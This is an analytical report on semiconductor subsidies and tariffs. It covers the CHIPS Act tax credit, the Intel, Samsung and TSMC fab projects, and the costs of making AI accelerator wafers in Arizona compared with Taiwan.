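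The act also created a tax credit, which can be worth more than a grant. It originally covered 25% of qualifying investment in factories for chips or chipmaking equipment. A July 2025 law raised the rate to 35% for property that enters service after the end of that year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Bipartisan Push for Semiconductor Credit Extension Expansion*. Samsung's grant, for example, was about $4.7 billion for a planned $37 billion investment. The credit would be worth $13 billion if all of that spending qualified at 35%, but the actual figure will be lower because not all spending qualifies.

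The 2025 law did not change the credit's deadline. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*, the credit will not cover property whose construction begins after December 31, 2026, unless Congress acts. The committee's leaders from both parties want an extension, and SEMI (2025), the trade association for chip equipment makers, backed a bill to continue the credit through 2031. Congress had not extended the credit by November 12, 2026. On that date, Michel's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (2026) argued for letting it expire.

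The deadline applies to the start of construction, so a company can break ground in December 2026 to secure the credit and then build slowly while it waits for customers. A rush of new sites late that year would be weak evidence of future chip supply.

While fabs are full, chipmakers keep most of the benefit of the credit. Michel, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a subsidy for data centers, which would be true if it lowered the price of chips. The four projects in this group provide no evidence that subsidies have made accelerators cheaper.

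The promise of subsidies also delayed some construction. The Commerce Department opened applications in February 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the act became law. Local media reported that GlobalFoundries, an American maker of mature chips, was holding back plans to build a New York fab until the act passed. TSMC cited uncertainty over its award when it postponed its second plant in Arizona. Permitting has also caused delays, particularly for Micron's memory plant in New York, which required a review because it would fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands. *Final Passage of BAAJA is a Major Win for American Economic Competitiveness* (Washington, 2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, Congress sent the president a bill meant to make permitting faster and more predictable.

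The grants became less certain after the change of administration. In March 2025, President Trump urged Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs were a better way to bring fabs to the United States. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron reached that percentage by announcing larger investments, without giving up grant money. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no publicly canceled or reduced awards, but 12 companies with preliminary agreements were still waiting for final awards.

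### Intel in Ohio and Magdeburg

Intel makes many of the processors it designs and has spent years trying to win outside customers for its fabs. In January 2022 it announced two leading-edge fabs in New Albany, Ohio, and expected the first chips in 2025. By February 2025 it had delayed the opening to 2026, and it then postponed it to 2030. In July 2025 Intel warned that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers.

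Work on Intel's Ohio site has continued slowly. EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* reported in October 2026 that workers had installed a major structural truss and that Intel planned to finish the first factory in 2030 and the second in 2031. For comparison, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites data on 635 fabs from 1990 to 2020 that averaged 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. The main cause of the delay is a lack of orders. Vugrincic (2026), in *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*, reports that Intel still calls the site a critical part of its strategy but adjusts the schedule to customer demand.

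Intel won the largest grant under the CHIPS Act, about $7.9 billion for sites in several states, including Ohio. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, using the remaining $5.7 billion of the grant and $3.2 billion from a related defense program.

The deal weakened the link between the money and new capacity by releasing Intel from the construction milestones in its original contract. Intel can now spend the $5.7 billion where it likes. In the model above, the tax credit still makes the next fab more profitable, but cash that a company receives whether or not it builds does not.

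But the deal may help keep a second American option for leading-edge chipmaking. The government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to deter a sale. If Intel would otherwise have sold or closed its fabs, the government's stake could preserve capacity without adding any.

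Demand has since recovered. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, writes that Intel canceled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Intel responded first in Arizona. Focal News' *Intel Resumes Construction on Fab 62 in Chandler, Targets 2028 Production* (2026) reported in November that Intel had restarted work on a partly built fab there after a year-long pause and expected production by the end of 2028. Finishing a partly built fab can shorten the response to a shortage by years. The Ohio site could eventually do the same, but it is too far from completion to help with the present shortage.

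Intel's Magdeburg project was even larger, with two leading-edge fabs planned at a cost of €30 billion. In 2023 the German government promised almost €10 billion in aid. Intel postponed the project in 2024 and canceled it in July 2025, before building anything. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) cites the cancellations of Magdeburg and a Wolfspeed plant in Ensdorf, also in Germany, as a sign that financial incentives alone are not enough. Both cancellations were setbacks for the European Union, which wants to double its share of world chip production to 20% by 2030.

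The subsidy would have covered a third of Magdeburg's cost, so the factory made financial sense if Intel expected it to earn back the other two thirds. Intel's cancellation suggests that Intel did not expect this, or that it could not raise its share of the money. Intel was delaying its Ohio factory at the same time, so there is little sign that Ohio took Magdeburg's place. The cancellation did not cause the 2026 shortage, because Magdeburg would not have made chips before 2027 even on its original schedule, but it will reduce supply in later years unless Intel or a competitor builds something else.

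### Samsung in Texas

Samsung is TSMC's main competitor in making leading-edge chips for other companies. It announced a fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In December 2023 it postponed full-scale production to 2025, and some trade press attributed the delay to slow payments under the CHIPS Act.

Samsung had largely finished the building but reportedly held off on installing equipment because it had too few customers for the chips, a second problem and one that a grant could not solve. In July 2025, it disclosed a contract worth $16.5 billion through 2033. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Tesla was the customer and that the Taylor fab would make its AI6 chip. The contract averages about $2 billion a year, which is small compared with the $37 billion that Samsung planned to invest in Taylor and nearby Austin. Tesla wants the chip mainly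 for cars and robots, so the contract will add less computing power to data centers than its size suggests.

Samsung's award equals 12.8% of its planned investment, more than three times the share that Lutnick favored. By July 2026, Samsung had not announced any change to the award or the planned investment.

Samsung's Texas fab will add much more to world supply if it fills orders that TSMC has no room for than if it makes chips that Samsung would otherwise have made in South Korea, where it already has leading-edge fabs. The Tesla contract is consistent with either case. An order that TSMC had turned away from one of the large accelerator designers would be stronger evidence that the fab is adding to supply.

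### TSMC in Kumamoto

Japan had more modest aims for its first TSMC plant. It offered up to ¥476 billion for a fab that would make mature chips for cars, cameras and industrial equipment, with Sony and the car-parts maker Denso as partners. TSMC finished it in 2024. Japan then offered up to ¥732 billion for a second fab beside it, and TSMC expected the two fabs together to process more than 100,000 wafers a month.

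The first fab does not make accelerators, and the market for its chips has been weak. The Congressional Research Service cites a December 2025 report that the Kumamoto subsidiary was losing money and that TSMC was changing the second fab's planned process from 6-nanometer to leading-edge. By July 2026 the second fab was described as a leading-edge plant under construction. Such a fab could make the logic dies for accelerators.

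Some of the mature capacity in Kumamoto may have replaced capacity in Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service also cites a January 2026 report that TSMC planned to cut mature production at Fab 14, a large Taiwanese plant, by 15–20% as demand shifted to newer chips. TSMC can make such cuts more easily with another mature fab abroad. If it uses the freed space and engineers in Taiwan for advanced chips or packaging, a subsidy for car chips in Japan could indirectly increase the supply of accelerators. There is no direct evidence that this has happened.

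The second fab is harder to classify. TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, which is evidence that it isn't simply moving capacity to Japan. But when TSMC changed the plan, demand for leading-edge chips already exceeded what it could make, so it would probably have added similar capacity somewhere without the Japanese aid. The subsidy and the success of the first fab are more likely to have determined where TSMC added capacity than how much it added in total.

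| Project | Public aid | Planned output | Latest position | Likely effect on world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Ohio | Share of a $7.9 billion grant, later exchanged for stock; tax credit | Leading-edge logic | First fab due in 2030 or 2031 | None so far, possibly additional later |
| Samsung, Texas | $4.7 billion grant, shared with Austin; tax credit | Leading-edge logic | Tesla contract signed in 2025 | Partly additional if it fills orders TSMC cannot |
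| TSMC, Kumamoto | Up to ¥1.2 trillion for two fabs | Mature chips, then leading-edge logic | First fab open, second under construction | Mostly relocated at the leading edge |
| Intel, Magdeburg | Almost €10 billion promised | Leading-edge logic | Canceled in 2025 | None |

### What studies have measured

Erten and colleagues produced some of the first evidence on the CHIPS Act's effects by comparing employment in 149 American counties that already had chip facilities with employment in counties that had other high-tech industries. The act added about 110 chip jobs per county, an increase of 12.7%. They also compared counties with fabs to counties with other kinds of chip facilities, and estimated a gain of 180 jobs per fab county. Scaled up to the whole country, both estimates imply 15,000–16,000 chip jobs. Construction employment also rose.

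Verhoogen, one of the three economists, concludes in Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that companies were not simply taking money for things they would have done anyway. The evidence supports this conclusion for hiring in the United States. It cannot show whether world capacity grew, because moving an entire fab from Taiwan to Arizona would raise American employment as much as building an extra one. The method also cannot detect any effect common to both groups of counties.

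A better test would compare companies that won grants with similar companies that applied and lost. The largest competition under the act drew 92 full applications and produced 19 awards by January 2025. If the losing applicants built most of their plants anyway, the grants probably added little. Researchers would also need to follow each company's plants abroad to detect relocation.

In a study first released in 2024 and since revised, Goldberg and colleagues tried to measure how much governments support chipmaking. They searched a database of trade and industrial policies from 2010 to 2022 and found 58 aimed at semiconductors, most of them subsidies. Support rose sharply after 2020. South Korea had promised $51 for every $1,000 of its annual output, compared with $42 in China. Goldberg and colleagues therefore do not regard China's support as exceptional for a country with such a large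 market.

Announced sums can differ from what companies receive, so the economists also estimated subsidies indirectly. They used 17,089 survey responses about wafer orders between 2004 and 2019, covering about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for companies without their own fabs. They inferred production costs from prices, then removed the effects of wages, technology, chip quality and experience. They interpret the remaining cost differences between countries as subsidies. By this measure, government support lowered production costs relative to Taiwan's by 6.8% in Japan, 6.6% in South Korea, 6.3% in China and 4.3% in the United States.

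These figures are rough, because any cost advantage that the model leaves out counts as a subsidy. They also changed between versions. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025) estimated the American figure at about 8% and the learning rate at 44%, twice the rate in the 2026 version.

One result is more stable and bears directly on relocation. In the 2026 version, if one country's foundries cut their prices by 1%, orders shift toward them strongly (an elasticity of 16.5 between suppliers of the same chip generation), while demand for that generation as a whole responds less (an elasticity of 7.0). Let σ be the larger number, η the smaller one and m the country's market share. The fraction of its new orders that comes from foreign foundries making the same generation is then

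(1 − m)(σ − η) / [σ(1 − m) + ηm].

For the United States, which had about 7% of the market in the survey, this comes to 56%. The 2025 version has much lower elasticities, 6.4 and 2.7, but gives the same 56%. Some of the remaining 44% would come from older or newer generations of chips, so less than 44% would be additional. This calculation suits ordinary years, when foundries have room for more orders. When every leading-edge fab is full, as in 2026, a new fab can find customers without taking them from other fabs.

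Goldberg and colleagues plan to simulate several governments subsidizing chipmakers at once. They argue that this could raise world output if learning is strong, but their February 2026 version does not yet include the results. It also leaves out memory chips, so it cannot show how subsidies affect the supply of HBM.

Zhuo and Tiew's *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing* uses data on fabs and orders from 2004 to 2015 to model what would have happened if TSMC had built Fab 14 in the United States instead of Taiwan. The American site would have required $1.2 billion more in investment, which subsidies on the scale of the CHIPS Act could roughly cover. But TSMC would have earned $1.6–1.8 billion less, with most of the shortfall in later years, once the technology had matured and cheaper Asian competitors could make the same chips.

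The result suggests that a one-time grant can pay for a move without making the new location competitive in the long run. It is not evidence that subsidies fail to add capacity, because the model assumes that buyers order a fixed number of chips whatever the price, so a new fab can only take work from another.

According to Miao (2024), a subsidy that improves foundry technology benefits buyers all over the world, but one government pays for it. The best subsidy for that government is therefore small unless trade disruptions are likely. On this view, national security is a stronger reason for a large subsidy than cheaper chips are.

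### Customers, engineers and lithography machines

The main argument that subsidies relocate chip production rather than expand it is that new fabs compete for things a grant does not create, such as customers. Customers were what Intel and Samsung lacked most, and both companies slowed construction when orders failed to appear, even though they had been offered public money. TSMC had more orders than it could fill, so its decisions depended less on aid.

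Engineers are scarce too. In 2023, the American chip industry's trade association projected that 67,000 of the industry's new jobs would be unfilled in 2030. TSMC had to bring specialists from Taiwan to install equipment in Arizona, which kept them from doing the same work at home. Japan eased this problem in Kumamoto, where the local government and universities started programs to train chip workers. Subsidizing training can add capacity that new buildings alone would not.

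The hardest limit at the leading edge is the supply of ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. If the world has N machines, each machine completes E exposures a month and each wafer needs L exposures, then monthly output cannot exceed

N · E / L.

Suppose ten machines each complete 80,000 exposures a month, and each wafer needs 20 exposures (round numbers for illustration). Together they can process 40,000 wafers a month, whether they are in Taiwan, Texas or Kumamoto. If a subsidy leads a company to install them where engineers need six extra months to get them running, the world loses 240,000 wafers of production.

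A subsidy gets around this limit only if it leads ASML to make more machines. That was more likely a few years ago. ASML sold 53 EUV machines in 2023 and 44 in 2024, so it probably had room for more orders while the Commerce Department was reviewing applications. By 2026 TSMC was describing equipment supply as tight. Intel is also buying again, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports that it plans to use the newest kind of EUV machine in volume production in 2028.

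GATE treats rapid expansion as expensive for a similar reason. It assumes that the extra cost of adding computing capacity rises with about the fourth power of the pace, compared with the square for ordinary investment, so doubling the pace multiplies the extra cost by about 16 instead of 4. The exponent is assumed rather than measured, but it illustrates why a subsidy during a shortage may mostly raise equipment prices.

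Governments have spent far more on fabs than on the companies that equip them. The Commerce Department opened a separate competition for makers of chip equipment and materials in September 2023, but Erten and colleagues found that the department had not finalized any awards by the time of their study. The American tax credit covers equipment factories in the United States, but it does little for EUV machines, which ASML assembles in the Netherlands.

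### When public money can add a fab

Subsidies are most likely to add capacity when a company wants to build but cannot justify the risk, as in the investment dip of 2023 and 2024. A government that pays 35% of the cost takes 35% of the loss if the fab stands empty, and it can borrow more cheaply than a struggling company such as Intel.

The CHIPS Act was too slow to make full use of the dip. The Commerce Department finalized its first large awards in November 2024, when the dip was almost over. The tax credit was better suited to the purpose because it was available earlier and did not depend on negotiations. Spending on factory buildings across all American industries rose during the dip, from $70 billion a year in mid-2021 to almost $150 billion in mid-2024, but that includes battery and clean-energy plants, which had their own subsidies.

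The case for subsidizing new capacity is stronger for a second supplier than for TSMC, which can pay for new fabs from its own profits and is already expanding as fast as it considers safe. Intel and Samsung are the only other companies close to the leading edge outside China, and both have struggled to fill their fabs. If public money keeps them in the market until one of them can make competitive accelerators, customers will have an alternative when TSMC's fabs are full. A second supplier would also limit TSMC's power to raise prices. So far, though, public money has not been enough to create that alternative, as Intel has had delays and Samsung depends on one large contract.

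A forecast for the whole American industry gives an upper limit on the effect. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) reports that analysts expect the United States to have 28% of the world's advanced logic capacity by 2032, up from almost none in 2022. That share would be the same whether the fabs were additional to world capacity or relocated from other countries. If all of the capacity were additional and wafers were the binding constraint, it would bring the growth of AI compute forward by 4.3 months at 2.5-fold annual growth, or 9.7 months at 1.5-fold growth. If only a quarter were additional, the gain would be between one and two months.

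The gain would be larger if accelerators took all of the extra wafers, but some would go to phone makers, who would otherwise have lost capacity to accelerator designers. The gain would be close to zero as long as memory remains the tighter constraint.

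## TSMC in Arizona and the cost of making AI chips in the United States

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, matters more to AI than any of these four projects because it already makes processors for Nvidia's accelerators. It also provides the best evidence of how much more it costs to make leading-edge chips in the United States than in Taiwan.

### How a $12 billion plan grew to $265 billion

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, at a cost of $12 billion. It planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there on its 5-nanometer process, starting in 2024, according to CNA, Taiwan's national news agency. In 2022 it announced a second fab, which raised the total cost to about $40 billion, and expected that fab to start making 3-nanometer chips in 2026 (TSMC, 2022).

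In April 2024, TSMC announced a third Arizona fab, which raised its planned investment there to $65 billion. It announced the fab together with a preliminary CHIPS Act award of up to $6.6 billion, which the Commerce Department made final that November. The timing suggests that the grant influenced the decision to add the fab, though companies often time such announcements to coincide with an award.

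TSMC has since added $200 billion to the plan, half in March 2025 and half in July 2026, with no increase in the grant. The plan now includes 12 facilities, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists them as ten fabs and two advanced packaging plants. There will also be a research center. The grant, which comes on top of the tax credit, has fallen from 10% of the planned investment, when that was $65 billion, to 2.5% now.

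On December 4, 2026, TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab, and President Trump told the audience that the company's investment had reached $365 billion. The White House repeated that figure in a release, according to 找新聞's *川普宣布台積電擴大投資美國3650億美元* (2026), and Fox Business's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) called it the site's "potential" total. TSMC disagreed the same day, writing in an email that its "official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion," according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

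The confusion came from a speech by TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei. 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資* (2026) reports that Wei recalled the increase from $65 billion to $165 billion and then announced "another" $100 billion, bringing the total to $265 billion. Trump added the new $100 billion to a total that already included it. A White House official stood by the higher figure when Reuters asked, but TSMC is making the investment, so $265 billion is the correct total.

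TSMC has probably spent less than a quarter of the $265 billion it has pledged, since the $65 billion plan covered three fabs and only one is running. The other two still need their machines. The full pledge equals more than four years of TSMC's current capital spending worldwide. Brown, citing Bloomberg, puts the cost of a single fab at more than $20 billion and expects the four newest fabs to open in the 2030s. BTW Media notes that TSMC has given no construction or production dates for those four.

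The Commerce Department credits a January 2026 trade agreement with Taiwan for TSMC's expansion in Arizona. Trump credited tariffs, according to 凤凰网科技's *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基* (2026). In July, Wei attributed the expansion to "strong multiyear demand from our leading U.S. customers," as quoted in Fortune (2026). TSMC has reason to keep the president happy, but demand explains why it is expanding at all, while tariffs and subsidies better explain why it chose Arizona.

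### What the site makes in late 2026

Only the first fab is making chips so far. The dates below come from *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), and *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (Phoenix Business Journal, 2026).

| Plant | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| First fab | Making 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024 |
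| Second fab | Building finished in 2025; machines due from the fourth quarter of 2026; 3-nanometer production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | Machines due from September 2027; 2-nanometer production due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Early construction |
| Fifth fab | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026; no production date |
| First advanced packaging plant | Early construction |

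The world's first 1.4-nanometer chips will almost certainly come from Taiwan, although Trump said that the fifth Phoenix fab would make them. TSMC expects to begin volume production with this process, called A14, in 2028. It also plans to use A14 in Arizona but has not said when. The second fab will have taken about five years from the start of construction to production, and at that pace the fifth would open around the end of 2031.

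The first fab makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which include the B200, according to 黃 (2026), in *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use a 3-nanometer process, which Arizona will not have until 2027. AMD has shipped millions of ordinary server processors containing Arizona silicon. AI servers need these as well as accelerators.

TSMC mentions "tens of thousands" of wafers a month for the campus but doesn't say how many the first fab makes today. The original target of 20,000 a month gives a rough idea of the fab's size. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs $17,000 and the logic in a B200 costs $900, which implies that one wafer is enough for about 19 accelerators. If Nvidia took all 20,000 wafers each month, it would have enough logic for about 4.6 million B200s a year.

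Nvidia must be getting far less than that, because Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026. If those chips average 50 to 100 square millimeters and more than 90% of them work, Apple needs roughly 7,000 to 15,000 wafers a month. Nvidia shares the rest with AMD and others. With 5,000 wafers a month, Nvidia could make about 1.1 million B200s a year.

The accelerator wafers still have to leave Arizona for advanced packaging, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC has only begun building its own packaging plant in Arizona, and Amkor, an American packaging company that works with TSMC, does not expect its new plant there to start production until 2028. Until then, an interruption to packaging in Taiwan would also stop production of accelerators whose processors were made in Phoenix.

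### Why an American wafer costs more

Published estimates of the cost gap differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association | 2020 | Building and running a US fab for ten years costs about 30% more than in Taiwan |
| Morris Chang, TSMC's founder | 2022 | Making chips in the United States costs 50% more |
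| TechInsights, a chip research firm | March 2025 | Processing a wafer in Arizona costs less than 10% more |
| Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive | July 2025 | AMD pays more than 5% but less than 20% extra |

The 2020 study, published before the CHIPS Act, attributed 40–70% of the gap to weaker government incentives in the United States. Su's figure is the most useful for estimating accelerator prices because it describes what a customer pays, but it is more than a year old, and TSMC has had plenty of power to raise prices since then.

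Construction is the main cause of the cost gap. In January 2023, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. He blamed labor, permits, safety rules, inflation and the cost of learning to build in a new place.

A building that costs over four times as much need not make wafers much more expensive, because most of the money in a fab goes into machines that cost about the same anywhere. Consider a $10 billion fab in Taiwan, with $2 billion for the building and $8 billion for machines (round numbers for illustration). In Arizona, the building costs $9 billion, so the fab costs $17 billion, or 70% more. But a building lasts much longer than the machines. If TSMC spreads the cost of the building over 20 years and that of the machines over five, the annual cost is

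- in Taiwan, 2/20 + 8/5 = $1.70 billion,
- in Arizona, 9/20 + 8/5 = $2.05 billion.

The annual cost of buildings and machines is only 21% higher. If they account for half the cost of a wafer, the wafer costs about 10% more. This helps explain how Huang's figure for buildings and the low TechInsights estimate could both be right.

Factory wages have little effect on the cost of making a wafer. TechInsights put labor at less than 2% of that cost, so tripling wages would add less than 4%. Skilled labor matters more before production starts, when builders and engineers who are new to the work take longer to get the fab running.

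TSMC's suppliers are also mostly in Asia. Wei said in January 2025 that chemicals cost about five times as much in the United States, and that TSMC found it cheaper to ship sulfuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and truck it to Arizona. Smaller sites also cost more to run per wafer. TSMC's largest sites in Taiwan can spread the cost of engineers, spare parts and chemical deliveries over more than 100,000 wafers a month, compared with 20,000 at a smaller fab. Building ten fabs in one place should narrow this part of the gap.

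Judging by TSMC's profits, the cost gap appears larger than one would estimate based on customers' prices. In AllMind's transcript of a 2026 earnings call, Huang forecast that new overseas fabs would reduce TSMC's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips) by 2–3 percentage points at first and 3–4 points later.

If overseas fabs bring in a tenth of TSMC's revenue, their margin would have to be 20–30 points below that of the Taiwanese fabs to reduce TSMC's average margin by 2–3 points. If the Taiwanese fabs spend 30 cents on production for every dollar of revenue, the overseas fabs spend 50 to 60 cents, or 67–100% more. This estimate depends on the assumed revenue share and covers Japan as well as Arizona. It also includes startup costs, because a new fab bears the full cost of its machines before it has many wafers to sell. TrendForce reports that TSMC Arizona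 lost NT$14.3 billion in this early period, but by July 2026 Chen described the first fab as contributing to profits.

TSMC's production costs can rise by a much larger percentage than its prices because its margin is so wide. The *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reported a margin of 67.7%. At that margin, a $17,000 wafer costs about $5,500 to make. A 20% price increase would add $3,400, enough to cover a 62% increase in production cost.

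TSMC's margin has risen despite overseas costs. It was 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). By the second quarter of 2026, it was about eight points higher. Huang also expected the start of 2-nanometer production to lower the margin by 3–4 points in the second half of 2026, more than the overseas fabs do at this stage.

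### What the premium adds to an accelerator

Let w be the premium on wafers, s the share of production cost that comes from logic dies, and c the production cost as a share of the selling price. If the seller passes on the extra dollars and nothing more, the price rises by

w · s · c.

For a B200, s is about 14% ($900 of $6,400) and c is about 18% ($6,400 of $35,000). The table covers both ends of Su's range, a premium of 50%, and a case in which packaging also costs 20% more in Arizona.

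| Premium | Extra cost per B200 | Rise in production cost | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on wafers | $45 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 20% on wafers | $180 | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% on wafers | $450 | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| 20% on wafers and packaging | $400 | 6.3% | 1.1% |

The increase would be larger if Nvidia kept the same percentage margin. The price would then rise by the same percentage as production cost, so a 20% wafer premium would add 2.8%, or about $980, to the price of a $35,000 accelerator. Most of that would be extra profit for Nvidia.

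Either increase is small compared with the rate at which accelerators improve. Performance per dollar has been growing by 49% a year, which makes up for a 0.5% price rise in about five days and a 2.8% rise in about 25 days. Memory prices matter more than the wafer premium. A 10% increase in the cost of HBM would add $290 to the cost of a B200, more than a 20% premium on its wafers would. Newer accelerators use more expensive 3-nanometer wafers, but the wafer premium would still be a small part of their price unless logic became a much larger share of the cost.

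Some buyers would pay even less. Nvidia sells the same accelerator whether its wafers come from Arizona or Taiwan, so it can spread the premium over all its sales. If Arizona supplied a tenth of the wafers at a 20% premium, the average B200 would cost $18 more to make.

### Whether Arizona adds to TSMC's output

TSMC's total spending is the best evidence that the company is not simply moving investment from Taiwan to Arizona. It spent about $36 billion on fabs and equipment worldwide in 2022, $30 billion in each of the next two years, and $41 billion in 2025. In July 2026 it raised that year's budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. The new budget is roughly double what TSMC spent in 2024, whereas total spending would have stayed about the same if the company were only shifting a fixed budget.

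TSMC's new spending total is also large enough to fund expansion in both Arizona and Taiwan. If TSMC spent the last $200 billion of its pledge evenly over ten years, Arizona would receive $20 billion a year. If total spending stayed at the 2026 rate, more than $40 billion a year would remain for everywhere else, about as much as TSMC spent worldwide in 2025. TSMC also plans more new plants in Taiwan than abroad.

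Demand supports the same conclusion, because TSMC's leading-edge fabs are already full. At the groundbreaking, Wei joked to customers that there were no more wafers to give them, and Su asked for some when she spoke a few minutes later.

Critics worry that Arizona takes cash and engineers that TSMC could use better in Taiwan. In the construction example above, the $7 billion spent on a more expensive building would have paid for 70% of another fab in Taiwan. But TSMC doesn't seem short of cash. Its net profit in the second quarter of 2026 was about 56% of its revenue, based on BTW Media's figures, so it could probably afford the extra fab as well, if it could find the land, power, machines and people.

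Engineers are harder to replace than funding. TSMC expects the full Arizona site to employ more than 18,000 people, three times as many as it planned for the first three fabs. It has already had to send specialists from Taiwan, but it should need fewer as workers at the first fab gain experience and help open the next ones.

There is only weak evidence that TSMC's American expansion has drawn resources from other places. Lokmat Times' *TSMC investment plans in Taiwan remain "unchanged" amid speculations* describes concerns that TSMC would send packaging equipment to the United States and invest less in Taiwan, which the company denied. Construction of the first Arizona packaging plant began only in 2026, so the plant cannot have taken much equipment yet.

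Japan may have lost more than Taiwan from TSMC's American plans, at least for a time. Fortune (2025) reported that those plans had made the company's delayed second fab in Kumamoto less urgent. Lokmat Times' *TSMC denies media reports on US expansion impacting global projects* reported that Wei attributed the delay to local traffic. Traffic alone seems an unlikely reason to delay a fab that customers urgently needed. At the time, TSMC still planned to use the Kumamoto fab for older processes than the ones in Arizona.

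The first Arizona fab is the most likely to have added to TSMC's total capacity. TSMC kept building it in 2023 and 2024 while cutting total spending, and the fab opened just as AI demand was taking off. Without its commitments in the United States, TSMC might have delayed that capacity. But it chose the site two years before the CHIPS Act passed, so the law was at most partly responsible. The later fabs are more likely to replace capacity that TSMC would have built elsewhere, because it now has enough demand and profit to expand without help.

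Even if those fabs were entirely relocated, only a modest amount of output would be lost. A fab that took six months longer to start in Arizona than in Taiwan would lose 5% of what it could make in ten years. TSMC can reduce that loss by waiting until a building is finished before putting scarce machines in it, and the second fab's building was finished long before its machines were due.

But the loss comes at the start, when a shortage may be at its worst. If wafer supply were limiting AI compute and such delays affected a tenth of the world's accelerator wafers, compute growing 2.5-fold a year would fall about 1.4 months behind its previous path. It would catch up once the fabs reached full production.

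## The tariffs in force since 2025 and the exemptions for data centers

A tariff on finished accelerators could raise their price far more than making their wafers in Arizona does. So far, the United States has exempted nearly all the chips and servers that its data centers buy, but it does tax much of the steel, copper and electrical equipment used in data center buildings.

### The April 2025 exemption and what followed in court

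On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs of at least 10% on goods from almost every country. The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives presidents special economic powers in a national emergency. The order exempted semiconductors, and on April 11 the White House's *Clarification of Exceptions Under Executive Order 14257* (2025) gave that word a very broad meaning. Its 20 tariff codes cover

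- computers, servers and their parts,
- processors, memory chips and simpler devices such as transistors,
- network switches and routers,
- solid-state storage,
- smartphones, monitors and display modules,
- the machines that make chips.

The exemption applied retroactively to April 5, and importers who had already paid could get refunds. It also covered chipmaking machines, so TSMC did not have to pay the general tariffs on those it imported for its Arizona site.

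Power supplies, batteries, fans and transformers were not on the list of exemptions. Instrumental's *AI Data Centers Paid $6B+ In Tariffs In 2025*, a rough estimate by a company that sells software to manufacturers, assumes that an AI server rack cost $3–4 million in 2025 and that tariffs of 20–25% applied to parts making up 20% of that cost. It puts the tariffs at $120,000 a rack, the lowest figure those assumptions allow. The highest is $200,000, so the tariffs were equal to 4–5% of the rack's cost.

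A server maker could avoid much of this by assembling the rack abroad, because a finished server was exempt even if it contained taxable parts. The 1991 duty on laptop screens created the same incentive, and the tariffs that Washington proposed for Taiwan in November 2026 would too. They would exempt servers and chips but not power supplies, batteries or fans shipped separately, according to *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026). At the proposed 15% rate, moving the assembly of a $3 million rack abroad would save up to $90,000 if taxable parts made up a fifth of its value.

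The general tariffs lasted less than a year. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The decision invalidated both the reciprocal tariffs and an earlier set tied to fentanyl and migration (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts argued that Congress would have granted such a power "expressly," as it had in other tariff laws, according to Pillsbury's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs* (2026).

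Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a temporary 10% tariff under a different law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The accounting firm EY (2026) noted that its exemptions closely followed the earlier list and again included certain electronics. The tariff was due to expire on July 24. On July 23, Trump announced new tariffs on 60 countries over forced labor (Datoc, 2026). Their legal basis was Section 301, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices.

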